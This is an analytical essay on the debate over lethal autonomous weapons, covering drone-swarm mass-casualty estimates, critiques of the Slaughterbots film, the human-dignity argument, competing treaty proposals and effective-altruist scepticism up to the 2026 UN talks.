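Zachary Kallenborn, a consultant who specialises in drone swarms, also wants governments to classify armed and fully autonomous swarms as weapons of mass destruction. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he argues that large swarms can exceed any threshold for mass casualties and are inherently unable to tell soldiers from civilians. The second reason is nearly the opposite of Aguirre's worry about selective killing. The two positions are compatible if software is good at matching appearances but bad at understanding situations. A drone could reliably recognise a uniform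 and still fail to detect that the soldier wearing it was wounded. If software became good at both, Kallenborn would lose his second reason, but Aguirre's worry would remain.

Kallenborn points out that classifying drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction would bring them under the treaties that restrict such weapons on the seabed and in outer space, and would give agencies that work to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons a reason to deal with drones. He cites a review that found twenty definitions of the term within the US government alone, so an official could accept every number in Aguirre's estimate and still reject the label.

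### Scharre's critique and the practical obstacles

Paul Scharre, who works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, attacked the film within six weeks of its release. In CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he calls it good propaganda but a miserable failure as an argument for a ban. Mind Matters (2018) lists four assumptions that Scharre found in the plot and considered questionable at best: that governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction, that there is no effective defence against them, that governments cannot keep military weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists can carry out large, coordinated attacks.

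The film's scenario depends on all four assumptions, because terrorists end up with the drones. The mass-destruction argument can work without the assumptions about terrorists, since a government could build a swarm and use it on its own population or a neighbour's. It still assumes that governments would want such a weapon and that defences would fail often enough.

In January 2018 Russell, Aguirre, Tegmark and their FLI colleague Ariel Conn published a reply. Turchin's *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* summarises their argument that countries may have reasons to build large drone forces, that defence against drones is difficult, and that terrorists could obtain many drones and coordinate an attack. Despite the disagreement, FLI had Scharre as a guest on its podcast about killer robots that July.

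The most important disagreement was about defence. Scharre noted that the US government was working on ways to shoot down, jam and hack small drones, and thought chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. Russell told Crowder that he knew of no effective countermeasure, and that the US Navy's laser could bring down only one fairly large drone at a time. Scharre's point suits a military base, which soldiers can surround with nets and guns, while Russell's suits a city, where protecting every street and square is much harder.

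There was little evidence to settle the matter. In January 2018 rebels in Syria attacked a Russian military base with a group of crude drones. Russia said it had defeated them, while a rebel movement claimed to have destroyed an expensive missile launcher. Kallenborn warns that both had strong reasons to exaggerate or lie. Sources also disagree on the number of drones, with Kallenborn giving ten and Turchin 31. Because the base was defended, the attack is weak evidence of how a city would fare.

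A sceptical reader of Aguirre's post raised more basic physical objections. In 2020 a $100 drone could fly only about a hundred metres, and models with a range of several kilometres cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. At 20 kilometres an hour, a swarm released from one place would take half an hour to reach people ten kilometres away, and the noise and sight of so many drones would alert people. Most people are indoors or in vehicles at any moment, and they would not have to shelter there long because the drones would quickly run out of power.

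These objections affect both numbers in Aguirre's formula. Raising the price of a drone to $1,000 has the same effect as cutting the success rate to 5%, and together the two changes bring the cost of 100,000 deaths to $4 billion. But Aguirre was projecting the price of mass-produced drones with near-future technology, so 2020 shop prices do not refute him. He replied that the critic had assumed that attackers' technology would barely improve while defenders protected every public place. He added that having to live behind nets and alarms would itself be a serious harm to society. The critic reasonably answered that defences would improve too, but neither side could show whether attack or defence would improve faster.

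The critic's stronger objection was that only a substantial arms industry could produce hundreds of thousands of autonomous killing machines, and no terrorist group has one. Aguirre largely accepted this, and agreed that for attacks that kill more than a thousand people, smaller states that make or buy the drones are a much greater risk than terrorist organisations. But he pointed out that arms companies export drones widely, and that weapons have passed from governments to armed groups before.

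Scharre doubted that a ban would help, because terrorists could still improvise robotic weapons. Russell answered with the example of the Chemical Weapons Convention. He told Crowder that chemical weapons are simple to make, but that the treaty has prevented mass production, partly because chemical companies must check who their customers are. The comparison supports a limit on large-scale manufacture, which is what the mass-destruction argument requires. It is less helpful on verification, because an inspector can recognise a stockpile of nerve gas, but two drones that look identical may differ only in their software. Kallenborn expects full autonomy to be very hard to verify for that reason.

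### Mass destruction and global catastrophe

In their chapter, written at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Maas and colleagues count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least a million people across several regions within a few years. A weapon that killed 100,000 people in one city would cause a historic atrocity, comparable to the bombing of Hiroshima, but would not meet that threshold.

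On Aguirre's assumptions, killing a million people would take two million drones and $400 million, or 20 million drones and $4 billion at a 5% success rate. Maas and colleagues report that consumers bought about five million drones in 2020. At that rate, the worldwide consumer industry would need roughly five months to make two million drones and four years to make 20 million. Most consumer drones could not serve as weapons, however, and Maas and colleagues doubt that very small drones could do much more than reconnaissance. They also cite a 2019 forecast that armed forces worldwide would buy only about 2,000 attack drones in the following decade.

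That forecast is out of date, because it came before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, where both armies use small attack drones in very large numbers. The paper had allowed for such a change. It said that governments preparing for war with an equal might step up production quickly, and noted that in 2020 the US Navy was discussing defences against swarms of up to a million drones. Without ruling out such swarms, it concluded that swarms were unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near future, since governments already had weapons at least as destructive, and that AI in and around nuclear forces was a considerably greater danger. It left some cases for further research, including the use of autonomous weapons for genocide or mass repression within a country.

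Turchin turned each of the critics' objections into a condition that would have to hold for drones to become a global catastrophic risk. The drones would have to cost less than $1 each, a hundredth of Aguirre's figure. Defences would have to fall behind. Major powers would have to build swarms as strategic weapons for use against civilians, which he thought likely only in a time of intense conflict. And artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking, would have to arrive late enough for people to build the swarms first.

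Turchin thought it unlikely that all of this would happen. He considered human extinction from drones alone possible but improbable, and saw a larger risk that drones would contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a new world war. Maas and colleagues report that Turchin, in separate work with David Denkenberger, predicted that autonomous weapons were more likely to cause broad instability than global destruction. Turchin and Denkenberger both study existential risk, and neither analysis supports treating the film's scenario as a threat to humanity's survival.

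Aguirre's claim was more modest, at least for the near future. He argued that some anti-personnel weapons could do as much harm as a nuclear weapon, and that they might become as large a threat as nuclear arsenals if governments invested even a fraction as much in them. The 2020 estimate supports the possibility of an attack on a city, if the success rate it uses is roughly right. The comparison with nuclear arsenals depends on decades of investment that no government is known to have begun.

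### Drones on the battlefield

FLI released a sequel, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, on 30 November 2021, just before the CCW's sixth review conference. In the press release, *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI Unless UN Acts* (Future of Life Institute, 2021), Tegmark called the weapons "cheap weapons of mass destruction" that anyone might soon be able to obtain. FLI asserted that combatants had used slaughterbots on the battlefield since critics dismissed the original film as unrealistic. It also backed the International Committee of the Red Cross's call for a binding ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

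The press release did not say where this had happened. The best-known candidate is Libya, where a Turkish Kargu-2 drone may have attacked fleeing soldiers without human control, according to a UN report that Maas and colleagues cite. Israel also used a drone swarm in Gaza in May 2021 to locate, identify and strike targets. If the drone in Libya did act without human control, autonomous attacks on people were possible by 2021, as Russell had said they soon would be. But both cases involved far fewer than tens of thousands of drones, and Israel's use of a swarm does not show that the drones chose their own targets.

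The war in Ukraine did not settle the question either. Maas and colleagues found reports that drones capable of full autonomy had flown there in 2022, but nobody could establish whether any had operated fully autonomously. In 2026, WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots' as fears over AI weapons grow* described AI-assisted weapons that had struck targets in Ukraine and Gaza under remote human control. Ukrainian civilians said drones had "hunted" them on their way to shops and schools. In such attacks a person decides whom to kill, though software may help with flying or aiming.

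NPR's *Killer robots: U.N. talks fall short of hopes for legally binding rules* (2026) cites a United Nations figure that drones had caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan that year, and notes that humans still controlled the drones, though very remotely. The figure is strong evidence that drones have spread to poor countries at war and that their users often kill civilians, but it is not evidence of autonomous mass killing. A treaty that covered only autonomous weapons would not apply to remotely piloted drones, however many people they killed.

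Drones have become cheap and common in the wars since 2017, as the film assumed. But no known attack has yet used autonomy to let a few people kill thousands, which was the film's central assumption. Russell guessed in 2017 that a wartime crash programme could produce such a weapon in under two years. His guess remains untested, because no government is known to have tried.

FLI now says more about who could get the weapons than about how many people one swarm could kill. After the Geneva conference in November 2026, Anna Hehir, FLI's expert on military AI, told NPR that the systems were likely to spread because, unlike nuclear weapons, some were easy to buy or even to make. She said individuals, non-state actors and criminal groups could have them. According to WGCU, human rights groups had expressed a similar fear before the talks and were also worried about police forces in repressive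 states.

The argument about scale gives little support to this warning. Russell observed that a criminal gang with a handful of drones could pilot them itself, and Aguirre did not expect terrorist groups to be the main source of attacks with more than a thousand deaths. But Aguirre had also argued that even a single drone that finds its own victim lowers the obstacles facing would-be murderers, who may lack the skill, fear arrest or injury, or be unable to bring themselves to kill.

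## The human-dignity argument and the different treaties the two arguments imply

The human-dignity argument is that letting a machine decide to kill a person wrongs that person, however accurate the machine is. It therefore applies even to a single death, whereas the mass-destruction argument depends on how many people a weapon could kill. A treaty based on the human-dignity argument would differ from one written to prevent mass killing, although the campaign and FLI now ask governments for almost the same thing.

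### The argument in its original texts

Christof Heyns brought the argument to the United Nations in April 2013, two weeks before the campaign's public launch. As special rapporteur on unlawful killing, he was an independent expert reporting to the UN's Human Rights Council. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Heyns (2013) assumed for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons could obey the law of war and would save lives on average. He asked whether it might still be inherently wrong to let them decide whom to kill and when. If it was, he wrote, no other consideration could justify using them.

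Heyns believed that a human being must make any decision to kill and take moral responsibility for each life lost. He argued that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so should not have the power of life and death over people, including enemy soldiers. He added that soldiers sometimes show more mercy than the law requires, whereas a machine built to meet the legal minimum could never do more. Yet he asked states only to suspend the testing, production and use of these weapons until they had agreed on an international framework, not to ban them permanently.

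Peter Asaro, a philosopher who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, had already made the argument in legal terms. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) separated the empirical question of whether a machine could make life-and-death decisions well enough from the moral question of whether it ought to make them at all. He compared killing in war with a trial, in which a defendant has a right to have people consider the case. Software would not satisfy that right even if it reached the correct verdict more often than a judge. Asaro argued that the law of war likewise obliges soldiers to consider the lives at stake, and that killing without doing so is arbitrary.

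In 2019 Rosert and Sauer, scholars at German universities, proposed making dignity the main argument for a ban. They wrote in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* that the victim, whether soldier or civilian, becomes "a data point in an automated killing machinery". The campaign's term "digital dehumanisation" expresses a similar idea.

The argument has four steps:

1. Only someone who can grasp what it means to end a life may decide to kill a person.
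2. A machine cannot grasp this.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects a person and fires, the machine has made the decision and no human has.
4. The weapon's user has therefore treated that person as an object, even if the person was a lawful target and nobody else came to harm.

The conclusion draws on Immanuel Kant's principle that people should never treat human beings as mere objects. *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a post on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), quotes Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn's version. They distinguish a machine that kills someone by accident from a robot programmed to kill.

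The claim that the machine makes the decision is the easiest to dispute. People design the weapon, choose what it should look for and switch it on, which Heyns called the "wider loop". The argument works only if none of this amounts to a decision to kill the particular person who dies. Asaro therefore asks for an informed human decision about the lives at stake in every use of force. A commander who orders a weapon to attack anyone who crosses a line has made a decision about a group of people without considering any of them individually.

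### Objections and replies

Bombs and artillery also kill without regard for the victim. Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (2015) argues that nobody demands moral reflection from other weapons, because they are incapable of it. The people who design, program and deploy an autonomous weapon could reflect instead, as could the politicians who authorise its use.

Asaro answers that we judge the person who chooses to use a weapon, not the weapon. A soldier with a rifle chooses a person, and a gunner chooses a place and a time and can consider who is likely to be there. The user of an autonomous weapon lets its sensors determine some or all of the target, place and time. This contrast is clear with a rifle but weaker with artillery, because a crew shelling a map square 20 kilometres away may know nothing about the people in it. The difference then looks like one of degree,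 depending on how much the user knows about who will die.

Landmines are the closest precedent, because they explode under whoever steps on them. Heyns wrote that the lack of human deliberation was among the reasons for banning them. But Rosert and Sauer's account of that campaign suggests that its most effective argument was that mines cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. The landmine treaty shows that many states will give up a weapon that its victims trigger, but not that they accepted the dignity argument.

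A harder objection is that potential victims may prefer the more accurate weapon. Suppose soldiers clearing a town would kill twenty civilians by mistake and autonomous weapons would kill ten. If Heyns's consideration is overriding, the commander must still send the soldiers, and ten more civilians will die. Heyns himself explained that such a case could arise because a frightened soldier may shoot an unknown person at once, whereas a robot can move closer and wait until someone fires at it. He also noted the argument that armies might then have a legal duty to use the robots, just as some human rights groups have said that armies should use precision bombs where they have them.

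Asaro argues that if software can tell civilians from fighters better than a soldier can, it should advise the soldier, who should still make the decision. This preserves much of the software's benefit when there is enough time and a working radio link. But as Jones (2020) pointed out in *FLI's Position on Autonomous Weapons*, a fully autonomous weapon needs no link, so it can keep operating when the enemy jams communications. The army must then choose between an autonomous attack, some other kind of attack, and no attack.

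Heyns also replied that autonomous weapons might reduce the deaths in each war but still increase the total by making wars more frequent. This is possible, but it is a prediction about how governments would behave and has nothing to do with dignity.

Rosert and Sauer also answer the blunter version of the objection, that someone killed by a machine is no more dead than someone killed by a person. They think who or what does the killing matters to the victim, who loses the right to be recognised as human in death when a machine does it. They think it matters even more to the society that does the killing, because a country whose soldiers no longer carry the moral burden may lose touch with humanitarian norms. *Crimes of Dispassion* similarly claims that autonomous weapons dehumanise their users as well as their targets, by making killing more routine and easier to authorise.

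The claim about the victim is difficult to assess, since a person hit by a missile usually cannot know who or what selected them. The claim about society is easier to test, but it makes the wrongness of autonomous killing depend on its consequences, which enough saved lives could outweigh. Anyone who wants to keep Heyns's overriding principle therefore has to show that autonomous killing wrongs the victim, regardless of its effects on society.

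Critics also often complain that dignity is vague. In a critical review of the argument, Amanda Sharkey (2018) lists Birnbacher, Pop and Saxton among its critics. Rosert and Sauer accept that the word has several meanings and no agreed definition, but reply that the law of war already relies on vague concepts, such as "civilian", "proportionality" and "unnecessary suffering".

This reply only partly succeeds, because lawyers have developed tests for some of those concepts. Asaro describes the ICRC's guidance on when a civilian becomes a lawful target. The civilian's act must be likely to cause military harm or hurt protected people, it must cause the harm directly, and its purpose must be to help one side against the other. A court can apply these conditions, though doing so takes judgement. Rosert and Sauer offer no comparable test for dignity.

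Other writers have tried to make the idea more precise. *Human Dignity in an Age of Autonomous Weapons* separates dignity as a status, which gives every person rights and duties, from dignity as respectful treatment. Germany's constitution makes dignity inviolable in its first article, ahead of the right to life in its second, and forbids the state to treat people as objects. This gives the argument a firm legal basis in Germany, but its basis in the law of war is much thinner. Rosert and Sauer concede that dignity is not a crucial concept in the CCW, and none of the ten guiding principles proposed in the experts' report of August 2018 mentioned it.

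Two American critics of a ban, Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, found the dignity argument hard to discuss because it ends in a moral principle that a person "either accepts or does not". Asaro replied that the law of war already contains the principle, since its rules assume that a human will apply them. Heyns cited the Hague Convention as an example, because it requires combatants to have a person in command. But machine commanders did not exist when diplomats wrote that rule more than a century ago, so it is weak evidence of what they would have wanted.

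### Why campaigners rely less on accuracy

At first, the campaign mostly emphasized the danger to civilians. Rosert and Sauer found the same emphasis in early documents from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Human Rights Watch and Article 36. This made sense, because campaigners had used the same argument to win bans on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008.

Rosert and Sauer agreed that software could not reliably tell civilians from combatants, and did not expect that to change soon, but they thought it risky to build a campaign on this argument. Opponents of a ban were already answering that better technology would solve the problem. A government could also offer to use the weapons only where there are few civilians, such as on the high seas, and so face restrictions instead of a ban. And the emphasis on civilians implied that killing soldiers with autonomous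 weapons was acceptable.

Human Rights Watch (2020) similarly wrote that new technology might solve some of the legal problems but would leave many other concerns, including the moral one and the danger of an arms race. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser to the ICRC, told NPR in November 2026 that letting an algorithm determine life-and-death decisions was "not something that you can fix with better technology".

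Humanitarian groups still make the argument from accuracy. Mary Wareham said in a 2025 Human Rights Watch press release that autonomous weapons "will invariably violate" the law of war. A single weapon that complied would disprove her claim, the weakness Rosert and Sauer wanted campaigners to avoid.

Better accuracy does not weaken the mass-destruction argument either, because it makes the selective killing that Aguirre feared easier. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Diplomat's Guide to Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024), weapons that are better at telling people apart will also be better tools for genocide and targeted killing.

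Appeals to dignity may also persuade the public more easily than legal arguments do. Rosert and Sauer cite polls in which 55% of Americans opposed autonomous weapons and 71% of Germans opposed handing control of weapons in war to AI. They regard this reaction as mostly visceral, and Sharkey agreed that an appeal to dignity could help campaigners for that reason. But the figures they cite measure opposition, not the reasons for it, and some respondents may have objected because they expected the machines to make mistakes.

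### Five weapons under two tests

The two arguments imply different choices about which weapons to ban. Under the dignity test, a weapon is unacceptable if it selects a person to kill and no human has decided on that person's death. Under the mass-destruction test, it is unacceptable if very few people could use it to kill very many. The table applies both tests to five weapons that operate without a human approving each attack.

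| Weapon | Dignity test | Mass-destruction test |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's missile defence | Acceptable: it fires at missiles | Acceptable: it can destroy only the missiles that approach the ship |
| Radar-seeking munition | Disputed: it targets equipment, but the crew may die | Acceptable: the enemy has a limited number of radars |
| Anti-tank drone | Disputed: it targets a vehicle, but there are people inside | Acceptable: the enemy has a limited number of tanks |
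| Border sentry gun | Unacceptable: it selects and shoots people | Acceptable: it covers one short stretch of ground |
| Swarm of people-hunting microdrones | Unacceptable: each drone selects and kills a person | Unacceptable: a few people could launch enough drones to kill thousands |

The swarm fails both tests, so someone who accepts either argument has a reason to ban it. Aguirre's estimate that someone could build such a swarm for a few hundred dollars per death matters only to the mass-destruction test.

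A fixed sentry gun that shoots anyone who climbs a border fence at night shows the difference between the two arguments most clearly. If the dignity argument is right, the gun's owner wrongs everyone it kills, even if it kills only two people a year and both are armed attackers whom a guard could lawfully have shot. But the gun adds almost nothing to the risk of mass killing, because its victims have to walk into range, and killing thousands would take a great many guns and a great many people willing to approach them. A single people-hunting drone also kills only one person, but the same hardware and software, copied ten thousand times, would make a swarm. Someone who worries only about mass killing may therefore still want to ban the drone, even in small numbers.

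FLI also objected to the gun because of the precedent it could set. Jones argued that letting machines decide to kill people would make it harder to insist on human responsibility for other decisions by algorithm, such as those in courts and hospitals, and for more powerful AI later. The evidence for this argument is thin, since armies laid landmines for most of the twentieth century and judges did not conclude from this that a device could sentence people.

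The two disputed entries raise a problem for the campaign. On a strict reading of Asaro's principle, a drone that chooses a crewed tank by itself is unacceptable, because its user has not considered the lives inside. The campaign's proposed ban depends on what the sensors are meant to detect, so a drone that recognises tanks could remain legal under restrictions. That rule is easier to write into a treaty, and armies would give up less under it. One defence of the rule is that software which recognises a tank classifies an object and makes no judgement about a person, but the tank's crew would still be killed, as infantry would.

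A ban on targeting people would also miss some weapons that could cause mass deaths. A swarm that attacked every moving vehicle in a city might pass the campaign's version of the dignity test, because its sensors would look for vehicles rather than people, but it could still kill thousands. A treaty would need separate limits on the number of such weapons or on where and how armies use them.

A treaty meant only to prevent mass destruction would require governments to agree on how many small anti-personnel drones are too many, and it could still allow sentry guns. A treaty based only on dignity would not need that limit. It would also apply outside war, since Asaro extended his principle to policing, crowd control, borders and prisons. He considered this approach new in arms control. Earlier treaties dealt with particular weapons and their effects, whereas his principle would govern how someone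 decides to use force.

### What the campaign, the ICRC and FLI ask for

All three organisations now want a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest. Stop Killer Robots' *Our policies* gives examples of weapons that the campaign would ban for lack of meaningful human control, including one whose user cannot limit where or for how long it operates, and one whose type of target could change during a mission without human approval. The campaign would also ban autonomous weapons that target people, "even when used with human control". Users of the remaining weapons would have to understand how the weapons work and the setting in which they use them.

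With the words "even when used with human control", the campaign goes further than Heyns did. He objected to killing without a human decision, while the campaign objects to any weapon that uses sensors to identify people as targets. Its proposed ban would therefore cover the sentry gun even if a guard checked the area, switched the gun on for ten minutes and watched it throughout. Stop Killer Robots' *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation* treats weapons that target people as a separate subject for prohibition.

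The ICRC published its demands for the November 2026 conference in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*. It wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target humans directly. For the others, it proposes limits on the types of target and on the area, duration, situations and scale of use. It says it does not aim to ban all autonomous weapons. Although it also has ethical objections, it justifies the prohibitions by the risk that using such weapons would violate the law of war.

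The Future of Life Institute (FLI) combines the two lists. Its *Autonomous Weapons Systems* calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target humans, are highly unpredictable or function beyond meaningful human control. FLI wants governments to regulate the rest, and refers readers to the ICRC's position. As in its 2018 pledge, it gives both moral and strategic reasons.

These positions used to differ more. In 2016 Human Rights Watch was still arguing for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons, with no separate rules for weapons that people could control. In 2020 Jones described an outright ban as the best outcome for humanity, though FLI's definition excluded missile defence. By May 2025 Human Rights Watch was reporting that the ICRC, civil society groups and many governments wanted to prohibit both weapons without meaningful human control and weapons that target people.

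The three organisations therefore agree about all five weapons in the table. They would ban the swarm and the sentry gun, and would allow the missile defence, the radar-seeking munition and the anti-tank drone under restrictions if people could predict and control what those weapons did. FLI has accepted a wider ban than the mass-destruction argument requires. The wider ban probably has a practical advantage, because diplomats can state a rule against targeting people in one sentence, whereas they could argue for years about how many drones make a weapon of mass destruction.

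The language of the two arguments has converged as well. On 12 November 2026, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the campaign issued a joint appeal asking states to spend one year negotiating a protocol that would prohibit some systems and regulate others (Human Rights Watch, 2026). In it, Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch spoke of the "existential dangers" of autonomous weapons, and the campaign's director, Nicole van Rooijen, warned of harm to human dignity. A year earlier, Stop Killer Robots (2025) had told the UN General Assembly that it was working against "threats to humanity and human dignity".

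The ICRC and the campaign still differ on some details, such as how to treat a munition that lies in wait for enemy vehicles and never switches itself off. The ICRC's ban on unpredictable weapons might not cover it, because its behaviour might be quite predictable, but the proposed limits on duration could. The campaign would prohibit the munition outright because nobody can limit how long it operates.

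The demands also differ on scale. For the weapons that a treaty would restrict, FLI's guide for diplomats lists limits on time and geography but not on the number of weapons or the size of an attack. The campaign's policy page lists no limit on scale either. The ICRC's proposal does, so it deals most directly with the swarm that attacks every vehicle in a city.

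## Why many in effective altruism doubted the cause, 2020 to 2022

FLI also had to defend its work on autonomous weapons to effective altruists, some of whom shared its fear of catastrophe but doubted that the cause deserved their time and money. Anthony Aguirre answered them in November 2020 in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*. He estimated the cost of a drone swarm capable of mass killing, and argued that autonomous weapons made a great-power war more likely and that governing them would be practice for governing general AI.

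Aguirre was replying to his impression of the sceptics' case, which he had not seen made in detail or in writing. A reader pointed him to two posts, both by the same person, on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The forum's *Autonomous weapon* page, which lists posts on the subject, shows 106 points for Aguirre's essay and 76 and 16 for the two sceptical posts. Readers vote for good writing as well as for views they share, but these totals do not suggest that the sceptics were a majority.

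### Bogosian's case against a ban

Kyle Bogosian published the first sceptical post in August 2017, a week after the company founders' open letter to the United Nations. He named FLI and argued that effective altruists should not join such efforts. In a much longer essay in November 2019, *On AI Weapons*, he concluded that the weapons were more likely to do good than harm, though he thought a neutral position was also defensible.

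Bogosian disputed the argument that governments will go to war more readily if their own soldiers are safe. He pointed out that the same reasoning would count against body armour, which nobody wants to ban. He also found that the civilian share of deaths in recent wars ranged from 0.3% in the Falklands to as much as 84% in Kosovo. If the share is half and machines replaced every soldier, each war would kill half as many people, so wars would have to become more than twice as frequent before total deaths rose. If the share is three-quarters, an increase of more than a third would be enough. Bogosian thought even that increase unlikely, because a government would still have to fear for its own civilians.

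In his calculation, he assumes that automation would not change how many civilians die in each war. He also leaves out the rare war that turns nuclear, the case Aguirre cared about most.

Bogosian also thought the campaign did harm. He argued that campaigners had the most influence in Western democracies, so they might weaken the United States and its allies without restraining Russia or China. He cited Google's withdrawal from Project Maven after staff protests. Maven was a Pentagon programme that supplied targeting data for strikes under human oversight. He wrote that anyone who still opposed autonomous weapons should work directly for a treaty and avoid stirring up general hostility to military AI.

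Bogosian did see one serious danger, that rulers could use the weapons against their own people. Soldiers who broke with their governments had helped the revolutions in Sudan and Armenia, and a machine built to obey the ruler would not defect. He considered this more important and more neglected than accidents or moral dilemmas. A reader of Aguirre's essay took the worry further, arguing that a lasting worldwide dictatorship might be about as likely as other existential catastrophes, and that autonomous weapons could help sustain it. This gives people who study existential risk a reason to want limits on the weapons even if they accept the rest of Bogosian's case.

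### A rehearsal for governing general AI

Aguirre's precedent argument begins with the agreements that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may one day require. If rival governments have to agree on limits to AGI, he argued, they will need institutions and experience that cannot appear overnight, and they could start building them by negotiating over autonomous weapons. He listed seven parallels:

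- Competitors are naturally drawn into a race, and the race is dangerous.
- Armed forces may become involved in AGI, and are certain to be involved in autonomous weapons.
- National governments are likely to be involved in AGI, and again certain to be involved in the weapons.
- Both fields are likely to involve secrecy and information that is dangerous to publish.
- Both raise serious questions of ethics and responsibility, perhaps more openly in the case of weapons.
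- Unpredictability and loss of control are central problems in both.
- Early versions may be dangerous because they work badly, and later versions because they work well.

As an example of the last parallel, an early autonomous weapon might kill the wrong person because it recognises targets poorly, while a later one might be reliable enough for a government to use for mass murder.

Aguirre also thought autonomous weapons offered military powers their easiest chance to cooperate, because most AI researchers opposed an arms race, the public disliked the weapons, and no strong industry yet depended on them. His evidence for public opinion was two polls that the campaign had commissioned. He added that bodies already working on AI rules, such as the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, deliberately leave out military questions to make agreement easier. They therefore give governments no practice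 in the disputes that would matter most in a race for AGI.

The most detailed replies came from a reader who was evidently Bogosian, since he referred to his own earlier posts. He argued that a ban would deprive engineers of practice in building safe systems, which mattered because the goal for AGI was to develop it safely, not prohibit it. Armies hold lethal equipment to unusually high testing standards, he said, so engineers could learn a lot from building it. Aguirre replied that hardly anyone wanted to ban every autonomous weapon. He said engineers could still practise on defensive and non-lethal systems, and societies could use other settings, such as the courts, to work out which grave decisions to delegate to machines.

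Bogosian wanted engineers to practice making a dangerous system reliable, whereas Aguirre wanted rival governments to practice setting a limit together and enforcing it. A ban on some weapons would give engineers slightly less practice but, if negotiators succeeded, would give governments the practice Aguirre wanted.

Bogosian also doubted that anyone had learned much from the 1997 landmine treaty about coordinating on AGI, though he admitted that he knew little about it. Aguirre preferred the analogy of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, and thought governments had learned something from it about managing a dangerous technology. Biology resembles AI more closely than mines do, because the same research can serve both medicine and weapons. But the convention is a better precedent for stating a norm than for checking that governments obey it, because it has no inspectorate and the Soviet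 Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining it.

Another reader questioned Aguirre's claim that governments could avoid a race by recognising that cooperation served them all, arguing that states can know this and still race because each fears the others will cheat. Aguirre accepted the point and apologised for writing unclearly. Negotiating limits on autonomous weapons would then be useful practice only if negotiators found a way to keep states from abandoning restraint, which is also the hard part of any agreement on AGI.

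Another objection was that AGI might not come from military work. One reader thought there was at least a 30% chance that the first sufficiently powerful system would come from work on science, engineering or commercial services, where a treaty about warfare might be the wrong tool. Aguirre agreed that this was quite possible and that work through bodies like the OECD would then matter more, but he wanted to prepare for several futures. Private companies have built the leading systems so far, which weakens the parallel between governing weapons and governing AGI, although armed forces now use some of these systems.

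Bogosian's warning about timing has held up well. He accepted that autonomous weapons looked like a relatively easy subject for military powers in 2020, but expected this to change as they became more useful in battle. Since then Ukraine has come to depend on drones, and its deputy prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said "We strive for full autonomy", as Mordechai Rorvig reports in *Militaries are going autonomous but will AI lead to new wars* (2026). Governments have not agreed on a treaty that could serve as Aguirre's precedent.

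### The chance of a great-power war

In his argument about war, Aguirre expected opposing autonomous weapons to respond to each other in ways that nobody had foreseen, and too quickly for people to intervene. A commander wants to know in advance what a weapon will do, but an enemy who can also predict it can exploit it. Each side therefore has a reason to make its weapons less predictable, and another to make them react faster.

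He also shared the campaign's fear that governments would fight more readily if their own soldiers faced less risk, and he thought attacks would be harder to trace. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) makes a similar case about wars between major powers.

Aguirre then put the deaths from a large nuclear war at one to seven billion in the first year, and cited estimates of between 0.5% and 20% for the chance of such a war over the next few decades. If autonomous weapons raised that chance by a tenth, say from 5% to 5.5%, the expected number of deaths would rise by between about 500,000 and 150 million.

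He also expressed the trade-off as a formula, in which a reader spotted an error. The symbols below are a reconstruction of the corrected version:

- H is the number of soldiers expected to die if humans fight a war.
- N is the number of people a nuclear war would kill.
- P is the probability that a war between human soldiers leads to a nuclear one.
- P′ is the same probability if autonomous weapons replace the soldiers.

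With human soldiers, expected deaths are H + P × N. With autonomous weapons they are P′ × N. The switch saves lives only if

H > (P′ − P) × N

Suppose the war would kill 50,000 soldiers and a nuclear war would kill one billion people. Replacing the soldiers would cause more expected deaths than it prevented if it raised the chance of nuclear war by more than 0.005 percentage points (50,000 divided by one billion), for example from 1% to just over 1.005%.

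Nobody can estimate the probability of nuclear war that precisely. By the same formula, if autonomous weapons lowered the probability by 0.005 percentage points, they would save 50,000 lives in expectation, on top of the soldiers. The calculation shows that the weapons' effect on the risk of nuclear war matters far more than the soldiers they spare. It doesn't show that the weapons are dangerous, because that depends on whether they raise or lower the risk.

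Bogosian concluded in his 2019 essay that autonomous weapons would probably make escalation somewhat worse overall, and on Aguirre's formula even a slight worsening could outweigh the soldiers' lives saved. But Bogosian also gave reasons to expect less escalation. A government that has lost machines is under less pressure to retaliate than one that has lost soldiers, and can accept money as compensation. He compared a brief firefight between machines to a flash crash, a sudden fall in share prices caused by computer trading, which seldom leads to a recession. Fast automatic defences might also deter a surprise attack.

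In the comments, he objected that Aguirre was describing weapons that seemed safe to their users yet dangerously likely to escalate a conflict. Both claims can be true if leaders misjudge the risk. A first attack may do the attacker very little harm, while the danger comes later, from how both sides' machines react.

Bogosian also estimated how many lives automation could save. About 87,000 people a year were dying in conflicts that involved states, and he assumed that automation might cut that by a quarter, which would save some 650,000 lives over three decades. He accepted that a 10% increase in the risk of nuclear war would outweigh this benefit, though he thought that figure too pessimistic.

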